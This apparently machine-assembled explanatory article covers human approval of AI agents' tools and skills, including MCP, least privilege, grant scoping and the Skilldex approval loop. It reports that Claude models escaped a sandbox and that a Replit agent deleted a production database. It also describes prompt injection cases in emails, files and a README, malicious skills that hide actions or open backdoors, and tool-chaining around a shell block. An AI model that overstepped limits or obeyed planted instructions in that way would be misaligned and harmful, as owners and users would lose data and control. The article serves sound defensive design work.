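# Human Approval Before an AI Agent Gains New Tools or Skills

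## What does it mean to review an agent's capabilities before a task?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as one that searches a database or sends an email. Without tools, a model can only produce text, so an agent's tools largely determine what it can do in the world. In a pre-task review, a person checks the agent's tools, its skills (packaged instructions), and the access rights that come with both before the agent starts work.

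In *Skilldex*, a paper about software for managing skills, Saha and Hemanth (2026) judged that most agent frameworks have no review step before a task, and that the agent loads whatever skills someone has installed and begins. A person can also step in while the agent works or afterwards, so the case for an early review depends on what a person can see and stop at each stage.

### The agent loop

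Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, Claude files expenses from a business trip. It reads each photo of a receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to open the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again. Nobody wrote that step in advance, so a person reviewing the task beforehand would not have found it on a list.

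An agent's mechanics are simpler than its behaviour. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, a program around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of calls.

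The model can only output requests to use tools. The harness runs the tools, so it can pause for a person's approval or refuse a request. The tool list is also written before the first query, so a person can read it beforehand.

The tool list needs careful reading because tools that look alike in it can differ greatly in what they let an agent do. Bolin's sample list has tools for running shell commands, updating a plan, searching the web and getting a weather forecast, the last of which the user added. The shell tool can run almost any command the computer will accept. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can touch. It doesn't sandbox tools that come from outside, so those have to enforce their own limits.

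### Tools, MCP servers and skills

Outside tools often reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the agent's software requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, a description and a definition of its expected inputs. The model picks a tool, the software sends the call, and the server returns a result.

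The maintainers designed these tools for the model to find and call by itself. They recommend that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that applications should make clear which tools the model can see. The specification's stricter requirements, marked "must", include treating the optional notes on how a tool behaves as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A person reviewing a tool list is largely reading the supplier's own description of its product.

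A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool specifies what can be done, while a skill adds when and how to do it, what tends to go wrong and how to tell that the job is complete. For example, a refund tool moves money, while a skill for handling refunds might tell the agent to check the order date, offer a voucher first and pass any refund above a set sum to a manager. The survey writes a skill as S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the attached resources, such as templates or scripts, and C is the conditions under which the agent should use the skill.

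In Anthropic's version of skills, the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill and opens the full document when a task seems to need it. A reviewer who reads only the names and descriptions has not read the instructions the agent will follow.

A skill made purely of text can cause harm by changing what the agent does with the access it already has, even though it opens no new system to the agent. A skill with scripts also brings its own code. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on skills, therefore assigns each tool a permission, and each skill a level of trust, a sandbox and a record of where it came from. Its main case is ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large agent marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

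### Two senses of "capability"

Writers on AI use "capability" both for what a model is able to do and for what an agent has access to. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) calls these absolute and contextual capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any imaginable access. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the resources and opportunities available to it, which the paper calls affordances. If a model knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, web browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

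A pre-task review covers an agent's contextual capabilities, which are the tools, skills and access rights it holds. Anyone with access to the agent's settings can change these, whereas changing its absolute capabilities requires a laboratory to train the model. The two can change independently, so a reviewer who checks only the tool list won't notice that the agent now runs on a stronger model. Still, much of what agents can do now lies outside the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the memory, skills and connections around a model rather than the model itself.

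Sharkey and colleagues also include reachable capabilities, which make the reviewer's job harder. These are the things a system could do with further access that it can obtain using the access it already has. For example, a model that cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse the web could open an online calculator. A tool list that includes a browser or a shell therefore leaves out many of the things the agent could do. Agents also don't always stay within the limits that people set. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

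A capability grant is a decision to let an agent have a capability, for one task or for longer. A grant can allow more than the person making it expects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside party showed how an attacker could use this access to steal a user's files. In the demonstration, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was an approved address. Anthropic's engineers concluded that an approved address is better understood as a capability grant that covers every function a program can reach there.

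### Four points where a person can step in

A shop owner who wants an agent to answer customer complaints might consider giving it four tools: one reads the complaints inbox, one looks up orders, one sends replies and one issues refunds.

This job is riskier than it sounds because strangers can send email to the inbox. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends an email telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, and the more tools it has, the more the attacker can do.

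When assigning tools, the owner sees their names, descriptions and perhaps the extent of their access. The agent has not started work, so the owner has no particular action to judge but can prevent a whole class of actions. If the agent has no refund tool and no other route to the payment system, it cannot issue a refund, even if it misreads a complaint or receives an email planted to trick it. In Anthropic's applications, a user can also set each action to run freely, require approval or stay blocked. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

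Reviewers usually follow least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The order tool should be able to read records but not edit them. Anthropic's engineers note that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that writes to a live system. National cyber agencies give similar advice. CISA (2026), the US agency, announced joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists strict privilege controls and human approval for high-impact actions among the guidance's recommendations. Least privilege does not prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs. For example, an agent that has to reply to customers could send one of them somebody else's address.

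A check at this stage also has to come before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, and three of them involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened a copied project whose settings file contained an attacker's command. Claude Code read the settings and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

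Some agents can show the user a plan before they act. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, the user can edit or approve the whole plan before the agent carries it out. A shop owner might read that the agent will go through the day's complaints, look up each order, refund damaged goods and reply to customers, and might remove the refunds. But if the agent writes the plan before opening the complaints, the plan can't account for a planted email or an unforeseen case. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often run into things their plan did not cover. Even after the owner removes the refund step, the agent can still use the refund tool unless the software also withdraws access to it.

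**Approving each call** shows the owner the most detail, such as a $400 refund for a specific order to a specific card. Refusing the call stops only that payment. The Model Context Protocol advises showing the inputs before a call is sent so that a person can catch accidental or malicious data leaks. Of the four points, this is the only one where the owner could spot the forwarded messages before they are sent.

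Approving every action takes a lot of attention, though. An agent that handles 200 complaints a day, with a lookup, a refund and a reply for each, would ask for approval 600 times a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people face many similar requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. More worryingly, the engineers observed that users gave each approval less attention as they saw more of them.

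Once the agent is in use, the owner can read its logs and notice patterns that no single call would reveal, such as one customer who collects a refund every week. By then the money is gone, but the owner can prevent the next refund by restricting the tool or removing it. Logs are also poor at exposing a hijacked agent. Anthropic's engineers warn that after a document containing malicious instructions has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

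### How the set grows

A review describes the agent as it stood on the day. A capability expansion is any later change that lets the agent do something it could not do before, or do it to more people or records. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every decision that expands an AI system's affordances. They had catastrophic risks and professional auditors in mind, a long way from a shopkeeper with a settings page, but the changes they describe happen at both scales. For the complaints agent an expansion could take any of these forms:

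- A new tool: the owner connects the courier's system so that the agent can arrange returns.
- A new skill: a colleague installs a downloaded guide to handling angry customers.
- Wider access for an existing tool: the order lookup gains the right to edit records, or the ceiling on refunds goes from $50 to $500.
- A changed version: the company behind the email tool updates it, and it can now send attachments.
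- A skill the agent wrote: the agent saves a procedure from its own past work and uses it again.

Only the first two look like additions. Wider access can leave the tool list unchanged, and a changed version may be just as hard to notice. Under MCP, servers should notify the agent's software when their list of tools changes, but the notice concerns only the list. The operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its name, and Anthropic's engineers caution that a decision to trust such a tool at installation may no longer apply. If a tool is installed on the user's own machine, a person can read the code and pin the version.

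Developers also have a technical reason to keep an agent's tool list unchanged. Bolin explains that Codex saves computation by reusing its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which includes the tool list. If a tool is added in the middle of a long conversation, Codex has to redo that work.

Some agents write their own skills, with no supplier or installation involved. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that select successful past runs, condense them into general lessons and package the result for reuse. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds its skills from successful runs. A complaints agent that writes its own skills might find that an immediate refund closes a case fastest and store that as its standard procedure, without any change to the four tools its owner approved.

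## Why decide what an agent can use separately from how it uses it?

The complaints agent that learned to close cases with quick refunds had the same four tools throughout. Its owner had decided that it could issue refunds but left it to decide when. Saha and Hemanth argue that most agent frameworks merge these two decisions. They propose, as a general principle, "explicit checkpoints before capability expansion, not after".

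Their description of the field is too broad to fit commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen had settings that limit an agent's scope, such as the folders or network addresses it can reach, and 15 asked for approval of individual actions, so at least ten had both. But having a setting doesn't mean a user has reviewed the agent's scope, since they can leave the default in place without ever opening the settings page.

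Engineers can also build the separation into software. In *AgentBound* (2025), a design for restricting MCP servers, a manifest first lists the general kinds of access a server may have, such as reading files or using the network. Each kind then becomes a specific permission for one folder or one exact web address. If the agent tries to add a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't list, the software aborts the run. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that shortens the agent's tool list before each session and then inspects every call during it. An agent that only has to summarise gets four tools, for reading files, fetching web pages, searching its memory and retrieving from it.

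### The source of the principle

Saha and Hemanth cite *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) for their principle, but that paper does not support it. The paper is about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, such as "the car keeps a minimum distance from other objects", and determines whether the property holds.

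The five principles in the 2017 revision of the paper concern modelling the environment, specifying the behaviour of the whole system, simplifying and explaining learned components, generating tests, and designing systems to be correct from the start. None of them mentions human approval or an AI system gaining new capabilities.

The passage closest to supporting Saha and Hemanth describes safe learning. Engineers compute a "safety envelope" in advance, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system only within that envelope. The limit is set first, as Saha and Hemanth want, but by calculation, with no human reviewer. Another passage weakens their case. Seshia and colleagues expect that in areas such as autonomous driving it will be difficult, if not impossible, to guarantee correctness at the design stage, so design-stage checks must work together with checks and recovery while the system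 runs.

The principle therefore needs an argument of its own. Saha and Hemanth give it only a few sentences, but a fuller case would rest on four premises:

1. An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have.
2. One decision about a tool covers every action the agent takes with it.
3. A reviewer who sees the whole set of tools can judge them in combination.
4. Some harm is irreversible by the time anyone discovers it.

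If all four hold, a person should settle the set before the agent starts.

### Taking a tool away

Telling an agent never to email customer data makes such an email less likely, but the agent may misread the instruction, ignore it or follow a planted message that overrides it. Removing the email tool rules out every course of action that uses it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) classes removing a tool, but not prompting, as genuine enforcement. Removing tools also limits what attackers can do, because anyone who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its loaded tools, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems.

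Withholding a tool doesn't prevent an effect that another tool can produce. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run code could write its own function for sending email. An agent can also use one tool to get around restrictions within another. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of a tool that runs shell commands but blocks dangerous ones such as "rm", which deletes files. The tool checks the text of the command but not the contents of any file the command runs. If the agent also has a tool for writing files, it could put "rm" in a script and run it.

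That example accompanies a scan of 10,121 MCP servers and 90,200 tools, which repeatedly found risky chains of tools. Some arose because one tool could bypass the checks on another tool in the chain.

So a reviewer who removes a tool has to ask what the agent could still do with the rest. A coding agent that still has a shell may be able to do nearly everything. The shop owner is in a better position because none of the four tools runs code. Kaptein and colleagues judged in March 2026 that most agents then deployed in enterprises also lacked unrestricted code execution.

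### What one decision should cover

One decision about four tools spares the shop owner 600 requests a day, but a mistake in that decision can affect many actions. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

Grants also tend to remain in place after the need for them has ended. Wang and colleagues describe how users widen an agent's scope each time they click "always allow", while the products offer no principled way to narrow it again. *MCP-38* describes the same drift among suppliers, who request more access as they add features, while nobody withdraws the old access when a feature is removed. A grant therefore needs built-in limits. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), the issuer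 signs each grant, which specifies a tool, the inputs it may receive, the type of operation and an expiry time. For example, the shop owner could let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 until the end of the month.

Even a carefully written permission can fail to control what it was meant to control if it is defined by a tool's name. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting. The calendar system then sends that person an invitation containing the meeting's details, which the email rule doesn't cover, so information leaves the company without approval.

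Tallam would attach the approval to the capability to send information externally, which both actions need. The same applies to payments. If only refunds above $50 need approval, an agent could pay out $400 as eight credits of $50 without approval. If the rule instead covered the capability to pay out value, by whatever tool, all eight would need approval.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) formalizes this idea for coding agents. A capability, written Cap[e, φ], covers a proposed call if the tool's type of effect is e and the details of the call pass the test φ. A typical coding agent has four tools, for reading files, writing them, editing them and running shell commands, but the design needs only three types of effect because writing and editing count as one. A person who allows writing inside one project folder therefore allows both tools to be used there. The test checks where a file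 path actually leads, so a shortcut inside the folder cannot take the agent outside it.

This depends on somebody labelling each tool with the right effects, and a reviewer might fail to label a calendar as a way of sending messages. Tallam applies the labels while the agent runs, but they are just as useful beforehand. An owner who searches the labels for every tool that can send information out would find the calendar as well as the email tool. Tallam's cases are worked examples on paper, so they show that the rule is coherent, but not how often real reviewers would get the labels right.

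### Judging tools together

Suppose the complaints agent can read all customer records and send email to any address. Each permission is reasonable, because the agent has to know what a customer bought and reply to people outside the company. Then an attacker submits a complaint that asks the agent to include the names and addresses of the last twenty buyers in its reply. The agent looks up the records and sends the email, and its permissions allow both actions.

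An owner who assessed the two tools on separate days would probably approve both. Reviewing them together lets the owner ask whether the lookup needs every record or only those of the customer who complained. If the software enforces the narrower access, the planted request reveals nothing about the other buyers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues more generally that each permission can look harmless while the whole configuration carries a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time misses.

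Tools can be combined in too many ways for anyone to read through a list of the combinations. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. GitHub's official MCP server has more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and 90 tools make 4,005 pairs. Some dangers arise only when three tools are combined, and twenty tools make 1,140 groups of three.

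Reviewers need categories. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three similar properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A reviewer then asks three questions about each tool, or 60 questions for 20 tools, and checks whether the whole set has all three properties.

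The complaints agent fails this test with four ordinary tools:

| Tool | Untrustworthy input | Private data | Changes things or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order lookup | No | Yes | No |
| Replies | No | No | Yes |
| Refunds | No | No | Yes |

The owner could let the agent draft replies and refunds for a person to send, which would leave the last column empty. That gives up much of the automation, and the rule would limit many other useful agents in the same way. However, the owner can apply it in minutes.

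Evidence from public tools suggests that looking for one obviously dangerous tool would miss most of the problem. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports on 12,230 MCP tools and an attack that chains three capabilities. Testing confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) had at least one of the three, but only two tools had all of them. Most of the rest served a single purpose but complemented each other well enough for an attacker to combine them.

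An agent's reach can also extend beyond its own tool list, because Parisel includes any actions it can influence other agents to take. For example, the complaints agent might have no access to the courier but write notes on orders that a separate shipping agent reads. A planted complaint could lead it to write a note that causes the shipping agent to redirect a parcel. An owner who reviews only the complaints agent's tools would not see this route.

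### Harm that nobody can undo

Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Engineers can restore the old code, but they may not be able to reverse the chemical changes. Tallam proposes sorting actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Sending an email belongs in that group because the sender cannot make the recipient forget it.

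When an action can't be undone, that is a reason to check before the agent acts, but approving each action separately also does this. Irreversibility therefore favours checking before the task only where approving each call is impractical, perhaps because the agent works overnight or makes too many calls for anyone to read.

A later check may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes, reversible tasks, and permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare. An owner following this approach would spend most of the review on refunds and replies and very little on the order lookup.

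### Needs that nobody foresaw

An agent that handles customer complaints may need a courier's tracking system when a parcel never arrives, or a translation service when a customer writes in Portuguese, even if its owner foresaw neither need. Wang and colleagues argue that this is normal for agents, because new sub-goals appear during the work and outside circumstances change, so a user cannot list every permission beforehand. They conclude that fixed, upfront authorisation cannot be a complete solution.

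Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, reach the same view by comparing agents with phone apps. Permission at installation works if people know what the app will need. But an agent's behaviour develops as it runs, so its needs may not be known beforehand. Asking each time is also difficult, because an agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and the interruptions would defeat the point of automating it. Wu and colleagues still see a place for upfront permission when a user connects an agent to their accounts.

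An owner who knows the list of tools will be incomplete may add extras just in case. The agent can then pass review with more tools than its task needs, which goes against least privilege. Without the extras, the agent will get stuck when it needs a tool that isn't on the list.

This means one review before the task cannot settle everything, but the two questions are still separate. When the agent asks for the courier's system halfway through, somebody still has to decide whether it should have that access, which is a larger decision than allowing one parcel lookup. *ToolFence* (2026), one of several designs for requests made mid-task, has separate procedures for granting a capability and for allowing a single call. The check on new access happens when the agent asks for it, instead of at the start of the task. Saha and Hemanth's wording allows for this, although their own tool places the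 check before work begins.

### Rules about the order of actions

A database query is harmless, and so is an email to a supplier. An email to a supplier just after a query of confidential prices may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about are of this kind, so no inspection of the separate steps will reveal them. Their general rule for judging an action has the form

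π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes next and Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action breaks a given policy.

One policy scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If the agent has read level 3 data on a scale that ends at 4, its next external email scores 0.75. The same email would score 0 if the agent had read nothing sensitive. A list of permitted tools is based only on the agent's identity and the type of action, so it either allows both emails or blocks both.

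Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies. Only three can be checked before the task: whether the agent's definition has changed since registration, whether its documentation is complete, and whether it is running within permitted hours. The other five depend on what happens during the task. The proportion means little, since the eight are illustrations and the paper is conceptual, with no experiments, but the examples still show that some policies cannot be checked in advance.

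A pre-task review can prevent some dangerous sequences by removing either half. For example, an agent without external email cannot read prices and then send them out. But an agent that needs both halves also needs a rule that applies while it works. In Tallam's design, an agent that reads confidential material loses the ability to send anything externally for the rest of the session. The complaints agent could not work under that rule if every order record counted as confidential, because it has to look up an order before it can reply. Somebody would have to decide which records the rule covers.

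A person can set the rule about the order of tool calls before the task begins, even though the calls are checked during the task. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* includes a policy that marks each ordered pair of tools as allowed, denied or subject to audit. Software applies the policy as the calls arrive, so the person doesn't have to watch for violations. The objection still holds against any claim that choosing the right tools makes runtime checks unnecessary.

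### Evidence that only use can provide

Before the first task, the owner has a supplier's description of the refund tool and perhaps a demonstration. The owner can't tell whether the agent will refund the right people until it has handled some real complaints. Strictly requiring review beforehand therefore seems to mean judging the tool when the reviewer knows least. An owner who waits for proof will never grant the tool, so granting it means acting largely on faith.

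Employers face the same problem with new staff and usually give them authority in steps. Zheng and colleagues draw this parallel, noting that an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need permission. They rate an AI system's technical ability, which they call "capability", on one five-level scale and the autonomy the organisation allows it on another. The organisation chooses a level of autonomy no higher than the system's ability level, according to the risk, how reversible the actions are and who is accountable. It can later raise or lower the permitted level without assessing the system's ability again.

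*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) applies such steps to individual skills. At the lowest of four levels, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, the agent acts alone while a person checks a sample of its actions. At the top level, it acts freely and people audit the results. A sales agent might assess potential customers at the top level and negotiate contracts at the lowest, during the same call. Agents cannot edit the fields that record these levels.

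*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires that, after an initial period of observation, a skill moves up a step only with evidence that the agent is competent at it and a recorded authorisation from a person. If quality drops, the system moves the skill back automatically, without authorisation. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), evidence from use can justify more authority, but only up to a limit that the person or organisation behind the agent has declared in advance.

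The shop owner could start by having the agent draft refunds, then let it issue refunds the owner has approved, and later let it issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The owner reviews the record from each stage to decide whether to grant the next. Even if the agent's results are consistently good, it can't exceed $50 unless the owner decides to raise the limit.

The necessary length of a track record is less clear, and *The Agentic Company OS* does not specify how outcomes should move a skill from one level to another. A short record proves little. If an agent drafts 200 refunds without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3/200, by the statistical "rule of three", with 95% confidence). At 200 refunds a day, that would be an average of three mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that future complaints resemble past ones. A track record is therefore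 better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, because a month without errors shows almost nothing about how the agent would respond to a malicious email if nobody planted one that month.

Automatic checks can provide evidence before an agent has built up a record. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) ties an agent's autonomy to how much of its work such checks can verify. For example, a script that compares each refund with the original payment would catch an overpayment on the first day.

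### The version that survives

The argument supports a rule that someone should decide whether to allow each new capability, or a wider version of an existing one, before the agent gains it. The rule applies before the first task, in the middle of one, or after a month of good results. The decision should specify the effect the agent may have and a limit on it, and take account of what the agent can already do. The argument does not justify a single review before the task that fixes the agent's tools and makes later checks unnecessary. Rules about how the agent uses its tools still have to operate while it works.

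The rule leaves open whether a person must make every such decision. *The Digital Apprentice* requires human authorisation for each promotion, while *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows policy to release more authority within the ceiling. Automatic widening is more defensible where mistakes are easy to reverse, as when the complaints agent is allowed to file more types of message without asking. For payments and outgoing email, the case for requiring a person's approval at each step is much stronger, provided that person has the time and information to judge the request.

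## How does a person approve skills before the agent starts?

Skilldex is a package manager that finds, installs and removes skills. Its makers, Saha and Hemanth, gave it a "suggestion loop" that proposes skills for a project and asks a person to accept or refuse each one before the agent starts work. The loop applies their argument for a separate decision about capabilities, but the person decides based on a few lines of text.

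### The suggestion loop

The user starts the loop with the command `skillpm suggest`. Skilldex then reads the first 100 lines of the project's README, which usually explains what the project is for. It also reads the agent's configuration folder, the lists of skills already installed, and the name, description, scripts and dependencies in package.json, a standard file in JavaScript projects.

Skilldex sends all this to a language model and asks it to propose skills. For each skill, the model gives a name, a reason and a suggested scope, which determines which projects can use the skill. It also has to check whether the skill is already installed, and whether it exists in Skilldex's public registry or somebody would have to write it.

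The user then sees the proposals one at a time and can accept each one, refuse it or change its scope. At the end, Skilldex prints the commands for installing the accepted skills. If an accepted skill isn't in the registry, Skilldex lists it as one to write.

This saves the user from searching a registry, but it leaves the choice of candidates to a model that may have read untrusted text. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, its README could contain a prompt injection that leads the model to propose an attacker's skill with a convincing reason. The loop also covers only new skills, so a bad skill that is already installed doesn't come up for review.

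Each skill has one of three scopes. A global skill is available to every project on the computer, a shared skill only to projects that have opted in, and a project skill to a single project. If two skills have the same name, the one with the narrower scope takes precedence, so a project can replace a global writing guide with its own.

Saha and Hemanth introduced scopes mainly to keep irrelevant skills out of the model's prompt and to settle clashes between names. A narrow scope also helps with safety, because a bad skill won't load in other projects. But a skill with project scope can still use all the access the agent has, which may include files elsewhere on the computer.

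### Three proposed skills

In Saha and Hemanth's example, the model proposes three skills for a computer forensics project:

| Proposed skill | Trust tier | Suggested scope | Model's reason | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forensics-memory-analysis | Community | Project | The project contains Volatility scripts | Approve |
| log-triage | Verified | Project | The project has several log folders | Approve |
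| malware-static-analysis | Community | Global | The project description mentions binary analysis | Refuse |

Volatility is a tool for examining a computer's memory. "Verified" means Anthropic published the skill, while anyone with a GitHub account can publish a "community" skill.

Saha and Hemanth don't explain the refusal, but there are good reasons for it. The model proposed making a community skill available to every project on the computer because one project's description mentioned binary analysis. The user could also have accepted the skill for that project only.

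Approving forensics-memory-analysis is harder to justify. The model's reason is about the project, and the user can check it by looking for the Volatility scripts. If they are there, a memory analysis skill would probably be useful, but that doesn't show that this particular skill is safe, and the screen shows nothing about its contents.

Saha and Hemanth report no user study of the loop, so it is unknown whether people who use it refuse unsuitable skills more often than people who simply install what they want.

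### Ways around the checkpoint

A user can skip the questions by adding `--yes` to the command, which approves every proposal at its suggested scope. Saha and Hemanth intended this option for automated setups. In the example, it would have approved malware-static-analysis for every project.

An agent may be able to install skills without a person's approval. Skilldex has an MCP server with one tool that proposes skills and another that installs them, and neither prompts the user. Saha and Hemanth present this as a convenience, since an agent can propose skills, request approval and install them in one session. But the design they describe doesn't require the install tool to check for approval. The agent's own software may still ask the user before each tool call. If it doesn't, an owner who wants to require approval has to withhold the install tool.

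The loop doesn't control manual installation either. It only prints commands, and a user can run the same command for a skill the loop never proposed. The registry stores descriptions and links, so the command fetches the files from the author's GitHub repository, where they may have changed since the approval. Installing by hand at least gives the user a chance to open the files first. Saha and Hemanth consider the manual step a limitation and plan to let the loop install approved skills directly.

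Users might also misread Skilldex's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a skill follows Anthropic's published format. A readable header earns 25 points and a description of at least 30 words earns 10. The remaining points are for things like including a name, keeping the main document within 500 lines and putting files in the right folders. A skill that steals passwords could score 100 if its author formatted it correctly. Wherever the score appears, Saha and Hemanth do warn that it doesn't measure whether a skill works well.

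Skilldex lets users install a skill even if it has a community label or a low score, such as 12. Saha and Hemanth call this "warnings over blockers" and argue that strict gatekeeping drives people to workarounds and teaches them to ignore quality signals. The argument makes sense for a format score, because a badly formatted skill can still be valuable. It is weaker for letting people install known malware, which none of Skilldex's eight checks would detect anyway.

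### What an approval screen should show

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does. It cites a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used a skill advertised as a GIF maker to download and run ransomware. Showing users the skill's name, a plausible reason and a scope would not have alerted them.

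The reviewer first needs to see the skill's instructions and scripts. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious and found 84.2% of the flaws in the main instruction document. One email skill contained instructions to blind-copy the attacker on certain messages and not to mention it. Another banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions, so approving it would also have removed a later check. A third was a near-perfect copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files. A reviewer could easily miss those lines without comparing the skill to the original.

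The screen should also list the access a skill requires. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) suggest that skills declare their permissions, users approve them, and the agent's software enforces them at every tool call. A weather skill should not be able to read private email. Without enforcement, users would have to trust the skill's author to stay within the listed permissions. Pirch and colleagues caution that users may still grant too much access, partly because of approval fatigue.

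Reviewers should see a skill's network destinations listed separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73.2%) did things that nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions. Undocumented network addresses were the most common kind of hidden behaviour. One skill called "math-calculator" opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A reviewer who saw an outside address listed for a calculator would have had a reason to hold off approving it.

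An author's name is useful only if someone has verified it. One actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills and impersonated a different brand in each. Jiang and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which let software check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it. Download counts are a poor substitute. The most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, the registry that the ClawHavoc campaign attacked, reached that rank partly through 4,000 fake downloads.

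Finally, the version number identifies the copy under review, which matters because the author can change the skill later.

| Information | On Skilldex's approval screen? | What the reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, reason and scope | Yes | Whether the project needs such a skill |
| Instructions and scripts | No | Whether the skill does what its description promises |
| Required access | No | Whether it could work with less |
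| Network destinations | No | Where it could send data |
| Author | Only "verified" or "community" | Who is responsible for it |
| Version | No | Whether this is the copy that somebody checked |

Some of this would be easy to add because Saha and Hemanth's sample skill file already has fields for the author and version, and the registry stores a link to each skill's files.

Reading the files takes much longer than answering a prompt. When two security researchers labelled 200 skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues, they needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill and initially disagreed about 34 (17%). At that pace, the three skills in Skilldex's example would take 45 to 90 minutes. Most users also know less about security than the two researchers.

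### How common unsafe skills are

The value of such a careful review depends partly on how many public skills are unsafe. Studies from 2026 give very different figures because they counted different things.

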